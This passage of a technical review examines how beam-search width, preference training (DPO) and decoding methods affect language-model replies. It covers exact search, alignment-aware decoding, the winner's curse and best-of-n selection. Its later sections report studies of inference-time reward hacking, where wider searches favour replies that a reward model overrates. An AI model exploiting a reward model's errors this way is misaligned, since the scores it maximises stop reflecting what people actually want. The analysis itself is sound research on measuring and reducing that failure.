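The empty translation is only about five times as probable as the full 12-token sentence, which is more probable than the vaguer 8-token one. The researchers found that texts like these were nearly always fluent and relevant once the required length was long enough for a complete sentence. Exact search is too slow for longer texts, so the finding doesn't show what the most probable 100-token reply would look like.

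Length is not the only problem in larger models. Among the instruction-tuned models they tested, Guanaco's most probable reply was often just a piece of the prompt. To deal with several faults at once, Yoshida and colleagues added a term to the beam search score:

score = log p(partial text) + log p(the finished text will be good | partial text)

A small classifier estimates the second term, trained on replies that the researchers labelled good or bad with the help of a reward model. They tested this on LLaMA-7B, a base model without chat tuning, using 248 instructions and five beams. Three human raters preferred the new replies in 55.0% of cases and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5%, and the rest were ties.

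This experiment supports their argument less strongly than the exact searches do. A reply counted as good only if it scored above a threshold that 82.4% of the training replies failed to reach, so the classifier steered the search towards replies that the reward model scored highly, as well as away from broken ones. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment suggestive. They didn't ask people to compare the new replies with sampled ones, so the result shows that beam search can be improved, but not that people would prefer its replies. They examined the most probable replies of two instruction-tuned models but didn't test the remedy on either.

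### Is maximising probability itself at fault?

Some of the failures clearly come from flaws in the model's probability distribution. Empty replies, copied prompts and placeholders can be more probable than any single good answer, and a wider or more exact search is more likely to find them. When Ott and colleagues trained a translation system on clean data, wider beams improved its scores. The exact searches by Yoshida and colleagues also support this explanation, because the most probable texts were good once a length requirement excluded the empty ones.

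Removing broken outputs wouldn't solve everything. Zhang and colleagues note that people often say "I don't know", and reasonably so, but that a chatbot that said it at every turn would be a poor conversation partner. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, as they may be here, always choosing the most probable reply causes this problem. Similarly, the most probable result of flipping a slightly weighted coin 100 times is 100 heads, but a typical result includes many tails. The problem for human-likeness will last, because no single reply can reproduce the variety of what people say.

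Whether people prefer the most probable reply depends on the conversation. Someone who asks for a fact may be happy with the most probable correct answer every time, and most of the instructions for which LLaMA-7B's most probable reply wasn't empty were requests for a fact with a single answer. But people may soon tire of the most probable reply when they want to chat about their weekend, even if it is fluent.

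A fair test would remove broken replies from a chat-tuned model's output, then ask people to choose between the most probable remaining reply and a sampled one of similar length. It would also need to follow the same people over many conversations, because this kind of dullness is hard to notice in a single exchange.

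## What happens when the model has been trained on human preferences?

Preference training changes the probabilities that beam search adds up, so that they also reflect an estimate of how much people would like a reply. A wider beam could therefore, in principle, find replies that people prefer. The two main tests gave different results. With summarisation models, five beams did clearly better than one, and larger beams did worse. With models that follow general instructions, width hardly mattered. People did not rate the output of beam search in either test.

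### The training objective

Preference training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which has usually been through the first stage of chat tuning, called supervised fine-tuning. It then looks for a new model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the new model's replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the new model's replies. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference model, even where moving away would increase the reward.

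This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each reply's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.1, a common setting, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a reply about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others, and an extra 0.5 makes it about 148 times as probable.

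DPO follows from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people choose reply A over reply B therefore depends only on how far training has raised or lowered each reply's log-probability. Suppose training has raised A's by 3 and lowered B's by 4. With β = 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.7, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose A about 67% of the time. DPO adjusts the language model until such predictions fit the choices people made. The trained language model can also serve as a reward model, as long as the reference model is still available for comparison.

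### Searching for probable text as a search for reward

Taking the logarithm of the solution and multiplying by β gives

β log π*(y | x) = r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) − β log Z(x)

The most probable reply is therefore the one with the highest sum of reward and β times the reference log-probability. Searching for probable text in the trained model favors replies that have high reward and are also probable under the reference model.

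Beam search has to rank partial texts, which nobody has judged. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show that the equivalence covers these too. The probability of a partial text is the total probability of all the replies that begin with it, so in an ideally trained model it already reflects the rewards of those replies. An opening scores well if many good replies, or a few excellent ones, start that way. Other researchers guide a search with a separate model trained to predict the eventual reward of a partial text, but according to this argument, a preference-trained model's probabilities already provide that guidance.

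The argument assumes training has reached the exact solution, which real training only approximates. It also assumes the search ranks replies by raw log-probability, because dividing by length changes the ranking.

Another difficulty is that DPO can shift probability to replies no one has judged. Rafailov and colleagues show that, once the trained model differs from the reference model, it must on average give the reference model's own replies a lower log-probability than the reference model does. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the replies people preferred. In that case, DPO tends to lower the probability of those preferred replies, although it lowers that of the rejected ones further. The lost probability goes to replies outside the training data, and a wide beam may well find some of them.

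Giving preferred replies a higher probability doesn't guarantee a better model. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that raising this probability didn't consistently raise win rates against GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model.

### A better reply can remain less probable

Even a perfectly trained model can give a worse reply a higher probability than a better one. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, explain this by comparing two replies under the exact solution:

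log [π*(A) / π*(B)] = log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B) / β

Suppose A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, so people would choose A about 62% of the time. Suppose also that the reference model gives A a log-probability 8 lower than B's, which makes A about 3,000 times less probable. The table shows the outcome for several values of β.

| β | Gain from reward | Gap in reference model | Log-ratio after training | Result |
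|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | −8 | −7 | B is about 1,100 times likelier |
| 0.1 | +5 | −8 | −3 | B is about 20 times likelier |
| 0.0625 | +8 | −8 | 0 | Equally likely |
| 0.05 | +10 | −8 | +2 | A is about 7 times likelier |

Length alone can easily produce a gap of 8. If each extra token has a probability of 0.7 under the reference model, a reply that is better because it is 22 tokens longer starts about 8 behind. With β = 0.1, its reward would have to be more than 0.8 higher to overcome the gap, so at least 69% of people would have to prefer it to the shorter reply.

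A wider beam can't correct this bias. With β = 0.1, a search that finds both replies returns B, the one people like less. A narrow beam might return A, but only because it missed B.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked the formula in a small simulation. One good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the model will switch to the second answer once β falls below about 0.132. The trained model switched at a β somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

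*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". If the reference model gives one of two replies a 99% probability and people prefer the other by 70% to 30%, a model trained with β = 1 still gives the first reply a probability of about 98%, so the majority would rarely see the reply they prefer.

### Beam search on Reddit summaries

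Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on Pythia 2.8B, an openly available base model. They fine-tuned it to summarise Reddit posts and then used DPO to train it on people's choices between summaries, with three values of β. For 256 new posts, GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset.

Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with one beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. With 256 posts, the uncertainty in the difference between two win rates is about 4 points, so the gain from five beams is probably real.

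The researchers ran a similar test on GPT-J 6B, which the research group CarperAI had trained on the same dataset with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that relies on a separate reward model. Two beams raised the win rate and shortened the summaries, while five and seven beams lowered the win rate and made the summaries much longer. Tests with larger beams ran out of memory. The best width differed between the two models, although the task and the judge were the same.

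The paper prints summaries of three posts at 1, 5 and 20 beams, all from the DPO model with β = 0.1. In one post, a security guard describes pushing a man in a wheelchair to hospital, and adds that he would have missed the man if he had been wearing headphones. The one-beam summary wrongly has the guard wearing headphones. The summaries from 5 and 20 beams are accurate and differ only by a comma, but they copy much of their wording from the post.

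In another post, someone's mother has pricked her hand on a used syringe at work. The five-beam summary is accurate and ends with a sentence taken word for word from the post. The 20-beam summary includes the same sentence, but then copies the post from its first line until it breaks off mid-sentence.

Rafailov and colleagues interpret the growing length as over-optimisation of the learned reward. The syringe example also fits a simpler explanation. Translation models that start copying a sentence are almost certain to continue, and a summarisation model could do the same. Long copied passages would rank especially high if the program divided scores by length, as common software does by default, but the paper doesn't state its scoring formula.

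Running the reference model with the same beam widths would help separate these explanations. If it also copied whole posts with 20 beams, preference training would not be needed to explain the copying. The comparison would also help explain the gain from five beams on Reddit posts. That gain may owe little to the reward, because Wiher and colleagues found that five beams also greatly improved news summaries from a model without preference training.

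### Were the tokens sampled?

It is also unclear whether these experiments used ordinary beam search. Rafailov and colleagues report a temperature of 1.0 and k = 50, settings for top-k sampling. They describe the switch to beam search as a one-line change to the code. If that line only set the number of beams in a program that already drew tokens at random, the program would have kept sampling during the beam search.

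The one-beam summaries would then have been random samples rather than greedy output, and the others would have combined beam search with random draws. Sampling at full temperature can produce errors like the one about the headphones. Some of the gain from five beams might therefore come from replacing pure sampling with a search. The paper does not explicitly identify its method, so this is an inference from its settings.

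Even if the search was ordinary, the result may not apply to chat. A model can summarize a Reddit post accurately by copying from it, at least until the copy becomes too long, but it has almost nothing to copy when someone asks "How was your weekend?"

### Ordinary beam search on instruction-following models

Berdoz and colleagues tested ordinary beam search on models closer to chat assistants. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on three collections of human or AI preferences: Argilla, Skywork and Nectar. Reward models then scored the replies at different beam widths. The scores varied slightly, but extra beams brought no meaningful improvement on any collection.

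This result may be compatible with the gain on Reddit summaries. If the one-beam summaries were random samples, the Reddit experiment compared sampling with search, while the Llama experiment compared narrower and wider searches. The experiments also used different tasks and judges. GPT-4 compared pairs of summaries, while the reward models scored each reply individually.

Experiments with sampling also suggest that more probable text doesn't always get a higher reward. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied a preference-trained version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They generated 2,000 replies with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They recorded each reply's reward and its log-probability under the model as it was before preference training.

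Combinations that produced more probable replies on average had lower average rewards (correlation −0.93). Among individual replies, however, more probable ones tended to have higher rewards (rank correlation 0.38). Both results can hold if clearly written replies are more probable and better liked at any one setting, while changing the setting moves average probability and average reward in opposite directions.

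The researchers explain the trade-off with the formula for the exact solution. The total log-probability of typical samples from the trained model stays near a constant, on average. This total is the sum of the reference log-probability and the reward divided by β, so one can rise only if the other falls. This limit doesn't apply to beam search, which looks for replies whose total is well above that of a typical sample, so both parts could rise together. The trade-off is therefore no reason to expect wider beams to lower the reward, but it does show that a decoding setting that favours probable text can reduce the average reward, at least as a reward model measures it.

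### Removing the reference model's bias

Berdoz and colleagues designed alignment-aware decoding to remove the reference model's influence on the ranking. It looks for tokens whose probability training has raised the most, rather than for replies that are probable under the trained model. For a complete reply, the logarithm of the ratio π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant. Ranking replies by this ratio would therefore rank them by reward alone. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, A would score 5 higher than B, whatever the gap between them in the reference model.

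There is some evidence that the ratio is also informative for single tokens. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The ratio identified the wrong details, while the other tokens' values changed little. This was one of a few examples chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often the ratio finds errors.

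Alignment-aware decoding runs as follows:

1. Compute the next token's probabilities under both the trained model and the reference model.
2. Discard every token whose probability under the trained model is less than α times that of the most probable token.
3. Among the remaining tokens, choose the one with the highest ratio of trained to reference probability.
4. Repeat until the model chooses the end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

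The following invented example uses α = 0.1, the value in the main experiments. All other tokens have a trained probability below 0.05.

| Token | Trained model | Reference model | Log of the ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | Greedy decoding chooses it |
| "Lovely" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | Alignment-aware decoding chooses it |
| "Zesty" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | Step 2 discards it |

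Without step 2, the method would choose "Zesty". A tiny change in an improbable token's probability can produce a huge ratio, and DPO rarely has enough data to make such ratios reliable. The filter works like the limits on search discrepancy that prevented the decline in translation. Setting α to 0.1 allows a discrepancy of up to 2.3.

Forty raters made 502 comparisons between replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork. They preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding of the same DPO model in 58.7% of comparisons. If each of the four rival methods received about a quarter of the comparisons, this result is only just distinguishable from an even split. The preference was clearer against greedy decoding of the reference model (71.7%) and against sampling two replies and keeping the one a reward model scores higher (73.5%). The study didn't include beam search,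 so we can't tell from it whether people would prefer alignment-aware decoding to a wider beam.

The raters' ranking of the other methods also differed from the reward model's. In the main experiment on Skywork, greedy decoding of the DPO model ranked fourth of five methods by reward but second with the raters. Choosing the better of two samples ranked third by reward but last with the raters. The results for ordinary beam search are based on reward-model scores, so people might have noticed differences between beam widths that the scores don't reflect, or preferred a different width.

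How well the method works may also depend on how developers trained the model. When they used PPO instead of DPO, the method scored higher than greedy decoding on Argilla and Nectar but much lower on Skywork, at 3.02 against 7.22. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that PPO doesn't preserve the gap between trained and reference probabilities that their method relies on.

### Beam search on the ratio

Alignment-aware decoding normally chooses one token at a time, but Berdoz and colleagues also tried beam search with the ratio as the score. On Skywork, reply quality fell rapidly as the number of beams increased. This happened even with α = 0.7, which limits the search discrepancy to 0.36 and so allows only tokens almost as probable as the first choice.

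They attribute the decline partly to predictable tokens. When both models give the obvious next token a high probability, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one. A less suitable token can then score higher if training happened to raise its probability slightly. A wider beam has more chances to include such tokens.

They addressed this with an entropy threshold. When entropy is low, meaning the model is fairly sure of the next token, the search ignores the reference model and ranks the allowed tokens by their probability under the trained model. When entropy is high, the search uses the ratio. With this change, the scores no longer collapsed, and larger beams could improve them.

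The collapse is not evidence against ordinary beam search, which ranks text by the trained model's log-probability and showed almost no change with width. The reference term in that log-probability introduces a bias, but it also favours fluent text. Removing it everywhere lets the search choose text based on small, unreliable differences between the trained and reference models.

### Why training leaves fewer plausible replies

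Preference training can concentrate probability on a few replies even when people like many others nearly as much. If replies A and B have the same reference probability, the exact solution to the training objective makes A exp((r_A − r_B) / β) times as probable as B. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, with β = 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.1 makes a reply about 10^43 times as probable. Sampling would then return practically the same reply as an exact search.

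Equal rewards don't produce equal probabilities either. If people like "It was fun" and "Good, thanks" equally, but the reference model makes one 15 times as probable as the other, the solution keeps that ratio for any β, because the objective doesn't reward variety for its own sake.

People's own choices may narrow the range further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that were rated equally correct. Raters tended to find a reply more helpful when a base model gave it a higher average log-probability per token. The researchers estimated the weight of this preference for typical text, α (unrelated to the filter above), at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

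If the reward includes α times a text's log-probability, the solution raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If the reference model produced two equally useful replies in a ratio of 60 to 40, the solution would produce them in a ratio of about 94 to 6.

That calculation probably overstates the effect. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula applies it to the log-probability of the whole text. If α applies to the average instead, the power for a 20-token reply is about 1.3, and the ratio becomes 63 to 37. For longer replies, the effect would be even smaller.

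With either calculation, equally useful replies of the same length keep their order. A wide beam would therefore tend to find the same reply before and after training. Training would mainly make sampling produce that reply more often, so the choice between sampling and search would matter less.

This narrowing should matter more for how human-like replies are than for how much people prefer them. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety by asking models for several replies, each with a probability. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, this brought the distribution of donations much closer to that of real people.

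### How much less do decoding choices matter?

Yang and colleagues tested how sensitive base and chat-tuned models are to sampling settings. The models answered science and mathematics exam questions at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, and then with both settings at 1.0, which allows many more unlikely tokens.

| Model | Accuracy with cautious sampling | Accuracy with full sampling | Relative drop |
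|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat-tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

Both chat-tuned models lost less accuracy than their base versions. The paper gives the typical loss for such models as below 10%, but the smaller chat-tuned model lost about twice that. Decoding settings can therefore still matter a lot after chat tuning, especially in small models. The experiment didn't include beam search, and decoding settings may affect accuracy on exam questions differently from how much people like a chat reply.

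Much of the narrowing in a model's range of likely next tokens happens before preference training begins. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, at successive stages of training while models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training with DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%, respectively. In another set of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training with either DPO or PPO then lowered it only to 2.17.

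Llama 3 Instruct went through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so comparing it with a base model can't separate their effects. Even if its human-likeness scores really do change little with beam width, preference training may not be the main reason. Testing each width on the same model before and after DPO would show how much preference training contributes.

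## Why can a more thorough search choose worse answers?

A more thorough search finds answers with higher scores, but part of a high score may be error. The more candidates a program compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose score is too high. If the errors are random, extra search usually becomes less useful but not harmful. Answers get worse when some kind of bad answer consistently scores too high, because a wider search finds more answers of that kind. Ordinary beam search is exposed mainly to these consistent errors.

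### The winner's curse

Suppose several replies are equally good, and a reward model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score is about 1.5 points too high with ten replies and about 2.5 points too high with 100. Choosing the top-scoring reply does no harm here because the replies are equally good, but its score overstates its quality.

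Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it, so the winner pays too much.

### A formula for the maximum useful width

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* applies this idea to beam search. It models each candidate's score as its true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is good, and its true quality is Δ higher than that of the other n − 1, which are all equally bad.

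The good candidate's score is right on average. But the search compares it with the luckiest of the bad ones, whose noise adds about

σ √(2 ln(n − 1))

to its score. Once this bonus exceeds Δ, the best bad candidate outscores the good one on average. The researchers therefore put the largest useful number of candidates at

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In the paper's version of beam search, each of the k partial texts gets k continuations, so there are n = k² candidates. The maximum useful width is therefore the square root of the limit on n, rounded down. The table shows three cases. Its last three columns are not from the paper and use the exact average of the highest noise value and the exact chance that the good candidate gets the top score.

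| Δ/σ | Limit on n | Maximum width | Maximum width, exact average | Good candidate wins, n = 4 | Good candidate wins, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2 | 55% | 26% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 5 | 82% | 59% |
| 2.5 | 23.8 | 4 | 9 | 91% | 75% |

The limit is very sensitive to the scorer's quality because it depends exponentially on the square of Δ/σ. It is also too strict for small beams. With three bad candidates, the simplified formula puts the largest bonus at 1.48σ, but its true average is only 0.85σ.

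There is also no abrupt change at the limit. When Δ/σ is 1, four candidates are more than the formula allows, but the good one still wins 55% of the time, compared with 25% if the pick were random.

### The experiment with reasoning questions

The researchers tested their theory on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each step of the search added a paragraph of reasoning, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. With a width of 1, the model wrote one paragraph at a time, with no selection among candidates.

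They compared two scorers. One was the model's own perplexity over the prompt and the reasoning so far, which amounts to ranking by average log-probability per token. The other was a process reward model, a separate model trained to estimate whether a reasoning step is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects.

| Scorer | Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
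|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Perplexity | Llama | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Perplexity | Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Step checker | Qwen | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Step checker | Llama | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Step checker | Mistral | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

The gains with the step checker are each about twice their standard error, if we treat the results at different widths as independent. The losses with perplexity are about 1.5 times the standard error for Llama and 1.2 times for Mistral. So wider search fairly clearly helped with the step checker, the better scorer, but it is less clear that it did harm with perplexity.

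The researchers also looked at 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly with a width of 1 and wrongly with a width of 4. The wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that selects for good scores will usually score better than a single sample, whether or not its answer is right. The researchers also picked only cases where the wider search was wrong.

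### Did the formula predict the results?

The researchers conclude that their analysis correctly predicts a maximum width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the step checker. But they did not measure Δ or σ, which they describe as "not directly observable". They inferred that the ratio must be low for perplexity because its results were flat or falling, and that it may be about 2.33 or more for the step checker because its results rose. This reasoning could explain almost any outcome. They suggest estimating the ratio from the scores of correct and incorrect answers to questions with known solutions, which would allow a real test, but they don't report such an estimate.

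They also did not find the point where the step checker stops helping. They tried no width above 4 because a single run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on one processor.

The paper also states that beam search is "guaranteed to help" up to the calculated width, but this doesn't follow from its criterion. The researchers derive the criterion as an approximate necessary condition, meaning that search can help only if it holds, but may not help even then. Their upper bound on the chance of a wrong choice reaches 100% at the calculated width. They argue that real searches are easier than their model because several candidates may be good and the beam keeps more than one, which makes the limit cautious but still doesn't guarantee that search will help below it.

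The assumption of independent noise is doubtful too. The researchers consider the errors independent because the model samples and scores each candidate separately, but a scorer that overrates confident wording will overrate it in every candidate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each judged correct by at least six of eight language models.

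### Random noise alone doesn't make search harmful

A more basic problem is that the model contains only one good candidate, however large n is. Every added candidate is therefore bad, so the good one's chance of winning has to fall. In a real search, the extra candidates come from the same language model as the first, and some of them will be good.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case. If each candidate is good with probability p, the chance that the top-scoring one of n is good is

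P = n p · E[H(Y)^(n−1)]

Here Y is the score of a good candidate and H(Y) is the probability that a random candidate scores below Y. As n grows, P approaches the share of the very highest-scoring candidates that are good.

We can combine this formula with the noise assumed in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. Suppose Δ/σ is 1, for which the maximum useful width is supposedly 1, and a quarter of candidates are good. A single sample is good 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the best-scoring of four and 64% for the best-scoring of 16. With normal noise of equal size, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be good, so the chance keeps rising as the number of candidates grows.

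A scorer that produced only noise would choose at random among the model's own samples, so accuracy would on average be the same as with a width of 1. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, scoring by perplexity must therefore have selected wrong reasoning more often than chance would, perhaps because the wrong paragraphs were more predictable.

How often very large scoring errors occur also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for ever higher scores raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit, errors are independent of quality, and very large errors are rare enough. The paper mainly addresses the opposite case, heavy-tailed error, where very large errors are common enough to dominate the highest scores.

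### Choosing the best of n replies

The best-known evidence of harm comes from best-of-n selection, in which a model samples n complete replies and a reward model picks one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n increases. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then used those models to select replies.

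As n grew, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. The gold reward R followed a simple curve:

R = d (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The quantity d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected replies and ordinary samples. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

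Because d² grows with the logarithm of n, the decline can be very slow. If the gold reward peaked at a divergence of 4, or about 150 replies, it wouldn't fall back to its starting level until a divergence of 16, or about 24 million replies.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* treats this decline as an example of its own mechanism, but Gao and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They showed that if the error is independent of quality and both are normally distributed, each extra point of score raises the expected true quality by

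Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality. The fraction is never negative, so this kind of error can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

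*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The error matters if it is larger for the replies that selection favours. In a simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made scores misleading only for the top few per cent of replies, and the true reward still fell once n was large enough. Despite its name, their "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem does not make a decline inevitable. It allows for four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

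*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested the explanation more directly, judging solutions by whether their answers were correct instead of using a gold reward model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 solutions per problem, and a reward model chose among them. The researchers also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical solutions. If the network predicted a solution's features poorly, the solution was probably unusual, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from its score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

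| Problems | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With 512 candidates, choosing the most typical solution gave better results on all three sets than choosing the one the reward model scored highest. This fits the idea that large searches find unusual replies that the reward model misjudges. The penalty doesn't always fix this, since on BigBench-Hard the combined score still did worse with 512 candidates than the reward model alone did with its best number of candidates.

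Training the reward model on more data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 replies per prompt. They trained reward models on different numbers of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that selection could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form is uncertain, but both curves imply strongly diminishing returns.

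The effect also occurs in robot control. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), models increasingly chose actions with overly optimistic scores as the number of candidates grew. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring actions, reduced the problem only modestly.

### What carries over to ordinary beam search

In ordinary beam search, the model gives the same text the same log-probability every time, so the scores contain no random noise. The "error" is the gap between how probable a text is and how good it is. Part of this gap varies from text to text with no obvious pattern, and the winner's curse applies to that part. The rest is systematic. For example, copied sentences, repetition loops and, under the raw score, replies that stop too early score higher than their quality warrants.

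The formula for the maximum width doesn't apply here because it compares selection with no selection, whereas greedy decoding, with a single beam, already selects the best of about 50,000 tokens at every step. If we put the number of extensions into the formula anyway, the largest chance gain for a bad extension is 4.65σ with one beam, 4.80σ with two and 4.94σ with four, so width would hardly matter. The extensions also aren't independent samples, since many of them share all but their last token.

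A wider search over tokens can still make answers much worse. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with five-beam search on mathematics problems, using base versions of Qwen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, 5 beams | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, 5 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 1.5B | 48.7 | 56.1 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
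| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 77.0 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |

The smallest model gained from the extra beams, while the largest lost most of its ability to solve the harder problems. The researchers attribute the loss to continuations that were too rare in the training data, which the model therefore scores too highly. Fine-tuning the largest model on about 10,000 worked solutions didn't help on GSM8K, where it still scored 54.7% with five beams, against 87.3% with greedy decoding. When they added a training term meant to raise the model's confidence in the worked solutions, it scored 87.9% with five beams, slightly above its 86.7% with greedy decoding.

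This shows that training can remove most of the harm, but not that overrated continuations caused it. The extra term gives the largest boost to tokens the model already considers likely, so it may just make the model more certain in general. The search in their pseudocode also adds up raw log-probabilities, which favours solutions that stop early. A fall from 54.6% to 8.8% looks more like the result of returning broken or unfinished solutions than of choosing slightly worse ones from a sound set.

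Even an error-free score can mislead a search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which beam search ranks each partial text by the exact average reward of its possible continuations and still drops the opening that leads to the best result. An opening that usually leads to a dull reply but occasionally to an excellent one has a low average, so a search guided by averages may discard it.

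The assumption that only one candidate is good hardly applies to small talk, so comparing more replies there isn't harmful in itself. Harm is more likely if the most probable replies share a fault, such as being generic. Preference training adds the errors of a learned reward to the model's probabilities, which is how Rafailov and colleagues explained the worse summaries from their widest beams. Experiments with best-of-n selection can't show at what beam width chat replies would start to get worse in this way, because beam search selects again at every token and there is no simple way to convert a number of beams into a number of complete replies.

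## When does a wider beam help, and how should the width be chosen?

A wider beam helps most when a prompt has few acceptable answers, as in translation, arithmetic and short factual questions. Even there, the gains usually level off at around four or five beams. For open-ended requests to chat-tuned models, the measured effects are small, some good and some bad. Keeping several candidates and choosing among them by something other than probability has worked better. The formula for a maximum useful width doesn't apply to ordinary beam search, so developers have to test each model to find the right width.

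### Few acceptable answers or many

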